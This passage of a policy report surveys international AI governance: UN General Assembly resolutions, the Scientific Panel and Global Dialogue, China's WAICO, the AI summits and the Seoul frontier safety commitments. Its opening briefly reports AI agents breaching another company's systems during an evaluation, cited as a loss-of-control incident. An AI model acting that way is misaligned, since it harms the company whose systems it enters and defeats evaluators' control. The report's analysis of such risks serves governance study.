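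The Panel can respond to events between its annual reports. On 21 September 2026 it released a brief on AI agents that had breached another company's systems during an OpenAI evaluation that summer (UN Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident*, 2026). Oweke cautions that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. They also appear after the events they cover, so a government that wants to know before a model's release whether it has crossed a capability threshold must get the evidence from the developer, or from a safety institute the developer has allowed to test it.

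## Getting a text through the General Assembly

The General Assembly resolution that created the Panel also set up the Global Dialogue, where governments can discuss the Panel's findings. Such resolutions are the Assembly's main contribution to AI governance. Every state can help write them, but their recommendations are not binding.

### How governments make a resolution

Any member state can sponsor a draft resolution. The sponsor writes a first version and invites other governments to informal consultations, where diplomats go through it paragraph by paragraph. Governments that like the text can sign on as co-sponsors to show their support. For its own large projects, the Assembly often has its president appoint two ambassadors as co-facilitators to run the talks and write the drafts. For the Panel and the Dialogue, the president chose the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, according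 to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*.

The calendar in eTrade for all's *AI Panel and Dialogue* gives the two ambassadors' timetable. They first consulted governments on 17 January 2025, took written suggestions from outside groups in February, and then circulated a paper listing possible elements of the text. They issued the first full version, or zero draft, on 19 March, and four revisions followed. With the last, on 17 July, they began a silence procedure, under which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects before a deadline. Costa Rica's ambassador, Chan Valverde (2025), and her Spanish colleague gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day. The text the Assembly adopted on 26 August differs from that draft in several places, so somebody must have reopened it.

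Some drafts go straight to the full Assembly. Others go first to one of its six main committees, which decides whether to recommend them. The Second Committee, for example, handles texts on trade, finance and information technology. Many drafts pass without a vote, but any government can ask for one, as the United States did over the Panel's members in February 2026. In a vote, a draft on most subjects needs only more votes for than against, and abstentions do not count.

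Sponsors prefer consensus because an Assembly resolution on how governments should treat AI is a recommendation, and its weight depends on how many governments support it. To reach consensus, the sponsor has to remove whatever a determined minority cannot accept.

The Assembly can make binding decisions about the UN itself. It can create bodies, appoint their members, set the UN budget and give the Secretary-General tasks. It could therefore create the Panel and the Dialogue by resolution, but it can only ask governments to test AI models, and they can decline.

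### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, its first devoted to AI, on 21 March 2024. According to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, the United States led the drafting, more than 120 other countries co-sponsored the text, and it passed without a vote. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador, told the Assembly that AI posed "existential, universal challenges", but SC Magazine's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use* quotes a narrower example from her speech, deepfakes that could undercut political debate.

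The resolution is mostly about development and human rights. Governments resolved to close the digital divide and, as IISD's *UNGA steers use of safe, secure, trustworthy AI for sustainable development* notes, encouraged each other to develop regulatory approaches to AI. The passage most relevant to frontier models encourages measures to test AI systems and reduce their risks before deployment. It does not specify which risks, who should test for them or what result should stop a release. The resolution contains nothing on biological weapons or loss of control, and it leaves out military AI.

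China led the second resolution, 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024, also without a vote. It had more than 140 co-sponsors, including Türkiye, whose foreign ministry describes it as a way to build AI capacity around the world. In the resolution, governments called for more help to developing countries and for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment, which is useful wording for a government that objects to export controls. The resolution offers even less on severe risk than the American one. It mentions risks in general terms, but its practical proposals are about helping more countries build and use AI.

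The gap in co-sponsors is too small to prove much, since neither power blocked the other's text and many governments backed both. A more useful result is the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", which appears in both resolutions and in every major UN text on AI since. Diplomats can now reuse it without dispute, but they have not agreed on when a model stops being safe, and a capability threshold would need that definition. The American resolution did not constrain its own sponsor either, and 18 months later the United States was rejecting global governance of AI.

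### What the Global Digital Compact lost in negotiation

The General Assembly first promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in the Global Digital Compact, which it adopted in September 2024 as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. Sweden and Zambia led the talks on the Compact. Their zero draft of April 2024, preserved in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, was more ambitious than the final text in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*.

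| Subject | Zero draft, April 2024 | Adopted text, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Reports every six months, early warnings when necessary, help with common assessment methods and definitions | Assessments of impacts, risks and opportunities, with no timetable and no warning role |
| Global dialogue | Experts from safety institutes take part and promote safety standards developed through the AI summits | Governments and "all relevant stakeholders" take part, with no mention of safety institutes or summits |
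| The UN's role in AI governance | "Central" | "Important" |
| Money for AI in developing countries | A fund with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025 | A request to the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options |

The co-facilitators began softening the text within about six weeks of the zero draft, when they changed its aim from governing emerging technologies to "enhancing" their international governance (Digital Watch, *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available*). The drafts do not show which governments asked for each change.

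The cuts in the first two rows matter most for catastrophic risk. A panel with a duty to give early warnings would have had a reason to seek recent test results from governments and companies. Including safety institutes would have brought the few officials who had tested frontier models themselves into the Dialogue, and the reference to summits would have linked the UN to the Western club then doing most of the technical work. The promise of a fund mattered too, because it was what developing countries stood to gain from the deal.

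### From the Compact to resolution 79/325

Governments had left the details of the Panel and the Dialogue to a later resolution, which became 79/325. Under the zero draft of March 2025, the Secretary-General would have chosen 20 experts to run the Panel, and the Assembly would have elected a second committee of 40 to advise them. Heads of state would have attended the Dialogue. These details come from *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* by CADE, an alliance of civil society groups that follows digital diplomacy.

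The second revision, of 4 June, dropped an independent committee to choose the Panel's members, an explicit mandate for the Dialogue, and the names of the UN agencies that would support both, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. It also added a rule that the Panel's report must be "non-prescriptive". *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by Global Partners Digital, a group that campaigns for human rights online, condemned the draft as a step backwards because it gave states more control. The Group of 77 and China also refused to support the draft, but because they wanted member states to have the leading role and developing countries to get more help.

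The paragraph on what the Dialogue should lead to changed with each draft from then on. The June draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) provided only for a chapter on AI in a later review of the Compact. In the next revision, the co-facilitators proposed a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance. By 17 July, the draft called for governments to negotiate a declaration that companies and other groups could also endorse. The adopted text includes neither the resolution nor the declaration. The General Assembly instead decided that the co-chairs of the second Dialogue would consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas", as an input to the review.

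A declaration would not have bound anyone either, but negotiating one would have made governments propose and defend wording on frontier models and shown who objected to what. Consultations, by contrast, can end with just a list of topics that everyone finds important.

Negotiation improved the text in a few places. The June draft encouraged candidates for the Panel to disclose conflicts of interest, but the final text requires it. The Assembly will also hear from the Panel's co-chairs up to twice a year instead of once. According to a United Nations (2026) announcement, the three agencies whose names had disappeared (the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office) run the Dialogue's secretariat anyway, together with the Secretary-General's office. They have to do so within existing resources, so anything beyond those depends on donors. CSIS called the result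 a "minimum common denominator".

### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, more than two years after the Compact's zero draft. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service, reports more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. By either count, the Dialogue was several times the size of the Bletchley summit, although the UN had invited all 193 members.

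The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, had divided the programme into four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI; AI divides; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights. They had consulted for six months beforehand and received over 1,500 written submissions. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) notes that civil society sent the largest share and that more than half of all submissions came from Asia and Africa.

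In these consultations, governments preferred capacity-building to safety, though this does not mean that they dismiss safety. A ministry with no AI specialists and little computing power may reasonably want to build up both first, and it needs them to judge a safety claim at all. But this preference affects what the Assembly can produce, because only governments vote there. A sponsor of a text on catastrophic risk cannot rely on enthusiastic civil society groups to get it passed.

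The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. A speech by an adviser committed the country to very little, but Aneja and Gupta are not quite right to describe it as absent. The EU sent a director-general of the European Commission, who asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

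The Dialogue decided nothing about frontier AI, and the Assembly had not given it the power to. Its written result is a summary by the co-chairs, which governments did not negotiate. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four "areas of emerging convergence" that the co-chairs observed:

- AI holds promise for development, if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
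- Gaps in computing power, data and skills shape who can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring everyone together.

This list has no separate point on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, although the topic had its own plenary. It also omits catastrophic risk, even though the Panel had presented its warning about catastrophic outcomes at the same meeting. Some of the experts Tanner and colleagues convened afterwards were more positive. They credited the Panel's report with widening the UN's discussion from capacity-building to safety and security, and several saw Geneva as the first real chance for developing countries to shape global AI governance.

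Only one more session of the Dialogue is certain, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The resolution describes the Dialogue as annual but provides for only two meetings. It leaves the future of both the Dialogue and the Panel to the review of the Compact, in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. A government that wants the Dialogue to take on a continuing task, such as following up the Panel's warnings, would first have to get the Dialogue renewed.

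### A Russian resolution and a Turkish treaty proposal

The consensus has already proved fragile in the Assembly session that opened in September 2026. In late November the Second Committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together on civilian AI for development and supports the Panel and the Dialogue. The full Assembly makes the final decision on texts its committees approve.

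Many countries that had voted for the Panel's members in February, including Japan, Norway, Switzerland and the EU's members, now opposed a text supporting the Panel. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that Russia was trying to influence the review of UN digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States objected to the substance, saying that the draft favoured particular technologies. Mexico voted yes but asked that the Assembly's existing mandates for the two bodies be respected. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

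The vote probably split more over the sponsor and the timing than over the subject. A safety resolution drafted by one of the rival powers will attract opponents who might have accepted the same wording from Costa Rica or Estonia. That matters because a narrow majority adds little authority to a non-binding text.

In September 2026, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye told the Assembly that a common legal framework for AI was long overdue and called for a UN convention, a treaty that binds the states that ratify it. Jahangir and Hendrix collected the positions of 11 governments from that week, and only Türkiye's includes such a convention. Argentina, India and Nigeria would be hard to win over because they dislike outside limits.

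A sponsor seeking a convention would normally first need a resolution that sets up a negotiating committee. This can work even when states are divided at the outset, as they were over the UN's cybercrime treaty. In December 2019 the Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to back a Russian proposal to draft that treaty. Western governments had opposed the proposal but joined the talks, and the Assembly adopted the finished text without a vote in December 2024. The treaty then needed 40 ratifications to take effect.

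An AI convention on the same timetable would be ready for signature in about 2031. It would bind the United States only if the United States ratified it, and without American ratification most frontier development would stay outside the treaty. The convention could still require member states to report incidents or to criminalize using AI to build a biological weapon. Those duties would be useful, since an attacker may operate from a country with no AI industry, but they would not restrain frontier developers.

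### When to take a measure to the Assembly

The Assembly is the best existing venue for a text that needs the support of countries without frontier AI. Besides voting, small states there can help write texts and choose topics, a power that no summit host has to share. Costa Rica helped write resolution 79/325, and the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chose the main topics in Geneva and wrote the only official account of what governments had in common.

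The drawback is that severe risk has to share the agenda with many other topics. In resolution 79/325, the Assembly gave the Dialogue seven topics, from open-source software to human rights, for a meeting of at most two days. It also confined both the Dialogue and the Panel to civilian AI. Excluding military AI is awkward because a model that finds software flaws for a criminal can also find them for an army. CSIS suggests that states prefer to discuss military uses in separate security forums. That may be true, but it means that neither discussion covers the whole danger.

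The process is weakest after the meeting, because no government has to respond to the Panel's findings, explain why it has ignored them or report at the second Dialogue on what it has done since the first. Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to move towards mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines for frontier companies. The Assembly could recommend these but has no authority to impose them. It could more realistically invite governments to submit a short written reply to each annual report. Replying would be voluntary, but it would be clear which governments had not done so.

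The next opportunity is the consultation on common understandings that the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will lead. A sponsor could use it to propose shared definitions of "serious AI incident" or "dangerous capability", which safety institutes or national legislatures could then adopt. The proposal would have a better chance if it also offered developing countries training and computing time to test models themselves, because governments could then support it as capacity-building.

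## Founding a new organisation: the World AI Cooperation Organization

Governments that find the General Assembly too slow or too weak can found a new organisation by treaty. A treaty can oblige its members to accept inspections or pay into a fund, which an Assembly resolution can't do. China took this route with the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. It presents WAICO mainly as a way to help developing countries build and use AI, and has not presented it as a body that could test a frontier model or stop its release.

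### From proposal to treaty

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Xi Jinping promoted the idea that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea. The United States skipped the leaders' part of the summit, Tanner and colleagues note, so Xi could present China as the champion of AI cooperation without an American president there.

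Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, just under a year after Li's speech. That is fast for a treaty. Governments seldom agree to demanding duties so quickly, which suggests that the agreement requires little of its members.

A signature shows that a state intends to join, but the state normally commits itself only when it ratifies. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify and would now work to get the organisation running, according to *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. WAICO therefore had a treaty and a host city in November, but it was not yet a working organisation. Its leadership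 was still unsettled in the summer, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards policy.

### Who has joined

Guo put the number of founding members at 38. SESEC names 37 of them: the 29 original signatories and eight countries that signed two weeks later. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) gives the dates of the later signatures.

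| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
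| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

Accounts of African participation differ mainly because they were written at different times. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that Reuters counted ten African founders at the signing. Three more signed at the end of July. SESEC's regional totals don't match those of Reuters because SESEC puts Russia in Asia.

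Of WAICO's 37 countries, only China has frontier developers. The United States is absent, as are Britain, France and Canada, where Google DeepMind, Mistral and Cohere are based. The Netherlands and Taiwan, which WAICO would need in order to control advanced chips, are also absent. Even if every country except the United States joined, WAICO would cover only about a quarter of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' sample.

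India, Nigeria, Argentina and Türkiye are also missing from SESEC's list, so WAICO can't claim to represent the developing world as a whole. Countries can also join WAICO and still work with the West. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain club, about three weeks before it signed in Shanghai, and Brazil and Kenya took part in the G7 summit in Évian as partner countries. These governments seem to be seeking offers from both sides, which is sensible for a country that has to import most of its AI.

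### What the agreement sets up

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Its purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. SESEC adds that any state may join, and that the Council can create working groups and admit non-member states and other international organisations as observers.

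WAICO is outside the UN system, although it follows the purposes of the UN Charter and the Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing. The International Civil Aviation Organization also began with a separate treaty, but became a specialised agency through a later agreement with the UN. Neither the ministry nor SESEC mentions such an agreement for WAICO. The General Assembly can therefore make requests of WAICO but can't instruct it, and the roughly 155 UN members that have not signed have no say in its decisions.

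The ministry and SESEC also leave out how the Council votes, who pays for the budget and how many ratifications bring the agreement into force. A government that wants to use WAICO for a safety measure should check those clauses first. If the Council decides by consensus, which China generally prefers, then China, Belarus or Dominica could each block a rule that restrained Chinese companies. Under majority voting, the other members could outvote China, but the only member with frontier developers would then have opposed the rule. If China pays for most of the budget, as founders and hosts often do, it will have a lot of influence under either voting rule.

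### Training, standards and open models

According to SESEC, WAICO has three priorities: training people and supporting joint research, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and helping the UN carry out the Global Digital Compact. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, describes the functions more technically as harmonising standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

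The most concrete offers so far come from China. At the conference that opened the day after the signing, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, Caixin Global reported. He also promised centres for applying AI, to be set up with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. Kazakhstan offered to host a regional office of WAICO. Spread evenly across the 134 countries in the developing countries' negotiating bloc, the training places would come to about seven per country each year. That could make a difference to a small ministry with no AI specialists, but it would hardly change who can build a frontier model.

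Many of these governments would value computing power more. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked at the conference for wider access to it and to advanced models. The Chinese pledges that Caixin Global lists don't include a fixed amount of computing time for other countries. Until WAICO has a budget and shared computers, its members will depend on what China or its companies decide to provide.

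### Little that bears on catastrophic risk

WAICO's stated aims include reducing risks and promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI", much the same phrase diplomats use at the UN. But the ministry, RCC and SESEC do not mention WAICO having any power to test models, collect incident reports or limit what developers may build. Xi's promise in Shanghai to keep AI safe and controllable referred to China's own laws and standards.

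A scholar writing for Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, has proposed a much stronger WAICO, able to harmonise safety standards and monitor whether members comply, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. WAICO as founded has part of the proposed standards role but, according to the published descriptions, no monitoring role.

Part of the explanation is that China and its partners tend to mean something different by safety. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, finds that WAICO treats AI safety largely as a matter of sharing capabilities with states that lack them. On this view, the danger is that a few countries will monopolise AI, and the remedy is to spread it. Spreading AI makes sense as a response to inequality, but it can make misuse worse because users can strip the safeguards from open models. An organisation that promotes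 open models without testing them first could help attackers as well as legitimate users such as hospitals.

WAICO need not oppose open models. In Shanghai, Guterres praised China's open-source work and called open source essential for access. In the same speech, he asked for mutually recognised standards on model testing, risk identification and liability. WAICO could take up that request without amending its treaty, since the Council can create a working group. The group could, for example, draft a minimum set of tests for biological and cyber abilities that developers should run before publishing a model's weights.

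Such a standard would reach China, one of the two countries that matter most. Just before the conference, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's bid to lead AI governance would have little traction without such models. The other members have a little leverage, because China wants them to adopt its technology and they could ask to see test results first. It is doubtful that they would, because most of them lack the experts to judge the results, and a government that gets a powerful model free or cheaply may not want to annoy the supplier.

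The more realistic use of WAICO for catastrophic risk is therefore to train officials in its member countries to run safety tests, recognise a serious incident and write laws against AI-assisted attacks. Those countries will need these skills whichever venue makes the rules. The training would fit WAICO's existing purpose and would not require the United States to join or agree.

### Supplement, rival or display

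Chinese officials call WAICO a "useful supplement" to the UN, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. Guterres seems to accept this. He called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xinhua's *China's top diplomat meets UN secretary-general* (2026) reports that he told China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, that the UN was ready to support it. Xinhua is China's state news agency, and Guterres has good reason to be polite because he depends on China's budget contributions. But he also has a practical reason to welcome help, since the Compact had left the UN without an AI fund, and in July 2026 he could say only that the UN would soon propose one.

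Others see WAICO as a rival. Tanner and colleagues describe China's aim as an "alternative institutional structure" for AI governance. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and leaves open whether members will get a real choice or end up adopting Chinese standards. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, sees WAICO as part of a contest between China and the United States that recalls the Cold War and is partly over who sets the world's norms for AI.

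WAICO would probably rival the UN through standards rather than open conflict. Suppose its members agreed on how to classify the risks of large models, a task that one Chinese research institute has suggested for it. Chinese companies would build to that classification, and officials trained by China would write it into national rules. By the time the Global Dialogue took up the same question, more than 30 governments would have a text to defend. The UN could still change it, but countries outside WAICO would be arguing against established practice.

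CEIAS also expects China to gain a standing group of countries that support its positions at the UN. There is some reason to doubt how solid that group would be. When the Second Committee voted on Russia's draft on AI governance in November 2026, Zambia abstained, although it and Russia had both signed the WAICO agreement in July. One vote doesn't prove much, but a country can accept Chinese training and still vote independently at the UN. CEIAS also notes that the US has made China look like the steadier partner by abruptly changing the terms on which foreigners can use American models.

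China replies that someone had to act. 经济日报's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, argues that governance lags far behind the technology, is badly fragmented and gives developing countries too little voice. It cites China's ratification in under four months as proof of commitment. The complaint about representation is fair, but the one about fragmentation is weaker, because another organisation with overlapping tasks adds to the fragmentation unless someone divides the work.

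There is some evidence for the charge that WAICO is mostly display. *China's WAICO proposal and the reordering of global AI governance* (Xu, 2025), a supportive commentary for a Chinese state broadcaster, called the original proposal a "geopolitical signal". China also held the signing on the eve of a conference that Xi opened in person. Still, governments don't usually found a treaty organisation with a permanent headquarters just for publicity, and many treaty bodies take years to start work. Better evidence will come when the other signatories decide whether to ratify and whether to pay. If they do neither, WAICO will in effect be a Chinese aid programme.

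## Winning voluntary commitments: the AI summits, the G7 and the G20

A summit can produce a promise within months because it needs only a host, a date and participants willing to sign, whereas a treaty organisation can do little until its members ratify and pay. Summits can also involve companies directly, while the General Assembly and WAICO work through states. Since 2023 governments have used summits to seek promises from frontier AI developers. Companies have kept some of these promises, but the summits have focused less and less on catastrophic risk.

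### How a summit produces a promise

The host government chooses the subject and, in the AI summit series, the guests. Its officials draft a declaration and circulate it to the other delegations, which ask for changes until most can accept it. Leaders or ministers adopt the text at the meeting, and a government that dislikes it can leave its name off. Meanwhile, the host negotiates separate pledges with companies. The approaching summit gives the host some leverage, because executives about to meet presidents and reporters want something to announce. Britain used the run-up to Bletchley to encourage leading developers to publish their safety policies, as a minister told the UK Parliament.

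Nobody has the job of following up on the commitments. The AI summit series has no secretariat, budget or fixed membership, and each host can drop the previous host's topics. The G7 and the G20 have fixed members but no permanent secretariat, and their presidencies pass to another country every year. Even in these groups, the host has a lot of power. In late 2025 President Trump announced that he would not invite South Africa, a full member, to the G20 summit he was to host a year later.

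### From "safety" to "impact"

| Summit | Main government text | Who signed | Who did not | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including China, the United States and Britain | None of the leading AI powers | The main subject |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (leaders) and Seoul Ministerial Statement | Ten countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries (ministers) | China | One of three main subjects |
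| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India | The United States and Britain | Marginal |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | About 90 countries and organisations, including China, the United States and Britain | None of the leading AI powers | Marginal |

The UK government (2023) presented the Bletchley Declaration as a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. Its signatories accepted that AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", as quoted by the journalist Chambers, and named misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity among the dangers. The declaration did not oblige them to address these dangers, but China and the United States had both agreed in writing that the dangers existed.

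Britain included China in the general declaration at Bletchley but left it out of the practical work. On the second day, a smaller group met to discuss testing models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but neither China nor any Chinese company.

South Korea and Britain hosted the Seoul summit six months later, mostly online, and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists much the same group behind the leaders' declaration as took part in the Bletchley testing session. These leaders also agreed to connect their safety institutes in a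 statement of intent on safety science (2024).

The next day, ministers from 27 countries went further and agreed to develop shared capability thresholds for severe risk. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives AI help with biological and chemical weapons as an example of such a risk. China took part in the ministerial day but did not sign. The agreement was the most demanding promise governments made at the summits. They intended to work on the thresholds before the next summit, in Paris, but adopted none there.

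France had renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit and filled much of the programme with jobs, investment, culture and the environment. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, for almost opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative sector", according to a TheNigeriaLawyer report based on the news agency AFP. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. China signed, so anyone judging only by the list of signatories would have thought it more committed to the summit series than Britain, which had started it.

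India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, welcomed the change of name as a sign that the international discussion had moved on. The final declaration was broad enough that the American, Chinese and British governments all signed it. India understood safety differently from Britain. In a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, tied AI safety in the developing world to inclusion, strong institutions and fair access to computing power and data.

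The companies' new pledges in New Delhi were modest. Leading developers promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. The language testing has some safety value, because safeguards that work in English can fail in Hindi or Swahili. But neither pledge covers when a company should hold a model back.

The hosts' priorities and the change of government in Washington probably did more to weaken the content than the longer guest list. The guest list is probably part of the explanation, but China and the United States both signed the strong wording at Bletchley, where 28 countries took part. As host of the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, Switzerland could put frontier risk back at the centre of the agenda, but it could not control how the United States reacts.

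### What companies promised in Seoul

The summit series produced its most specific text in May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that the total had reached 20 by February 2025. Besides the main American developers, the signatories include companies from Europe, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Zhipu AI was the first Chinese signatory, followed by MiniMax and 01.AI, but DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

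The companies agreed to take these steps:

1. Assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and monitor how close a model is to crossing them.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risks below the thresholds, including security for the weights of unreleased models.
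4. Refrain from developing or deploying a model at all if no safeguards can keep its risks below the thresholds.
5. Publish a safety framework covering these steps before the Paris summit, and tell the public how they are carrying it out, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The fourth step is a promise to halt development as well as release. This matters for loss of control, because a model that its developer cannot control may be dangerous before any customer uses it.

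Each company sets its own thresholds, tests its own model and judges the result, which weakens the voluntary commitments. Suppose one company sets its threshold at a model that helps a novice make a known pathogen, and another sets it at a model that helps an expert design a new one. With the same model, the first company might have to stop while the second could continue, and both would be keeping their commitments. The ministers' shared thresholds would have solved this problem, but governments never agreed on them.

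### How far companies have kept their word

At the earlier Bletchley summit, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had still not given Britain's safety institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary promises were enough, the responsible British department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

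The Seoul commitments had better results, at least in published documents. Twelve of the 20 signatories, but none of the three Chinese companies, had published a safety framework by the end of 2025. Most of the twelve frameworks came from the companies closest to the frontier, so the commitments reached the most important Western developers. Some of these companies also acted on their frameworks. In 2025, several developers added extra safeguards against biological misuse, which is the kind of response the commitments call for.

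The frameworks are much weaker than the promise. SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, scored all twelve in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The standard was demanding, since a company that copied the best practice from every framework would still have scored only 52%. But hardly any company had specified the capability at which it would pause development. That is a serious gap by any standard, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken a promise to stop if it never said at what point it would.

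Companies can also rewrite their policies. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety criticised it for this that November. Both changes show why it is hard to keep a promise to act alone. A company that stops alone makes the whole sacrifice, while its competitors carry on and the danger may hardly fall. A pledge would be easier to keep if each company had to halt only if the others did too, but the Seoul signatories promised individually.

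Bengio and colleagues observe that a few jurisdictions have started to turn voluntary practices into legal requirements. California's SB 53, for example, obliges large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A court or regulator in California can therefore enforce the practice, which no summit host could do. This path into law may be the best argument for voluntary commitments, since legislators can require a practice more easily once the companies have said that they can do it.

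Home governments can also follow up without a law. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump announced a voluntary accord with six American technology companies around the start of October 2026. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) lists them as Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia. Citing a White House statement, the Russian state outlet reports that officials met the companies again on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. It is too early to judge the result, but the US government met the same companies again after two months and secured commitments with deadlines, which is already more than the summit series has done since Seoul. The accord covers no Chinese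 company, and foreign governments have no part in it.

### The G7's Hiroshima Process

The G7 instead gave the follow-up to an existing organisation. G7 governments began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and it produced a code of conduct for developers two days before the Bletchley summit. The code contains 11 recommended actions. These include testing models before and after release, securing the weights, sharing information about incidents and reporting publicly on what the models can and cannot do. The testing should cover whether models can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The code does not set a capability threshold or require a company to stop at one.

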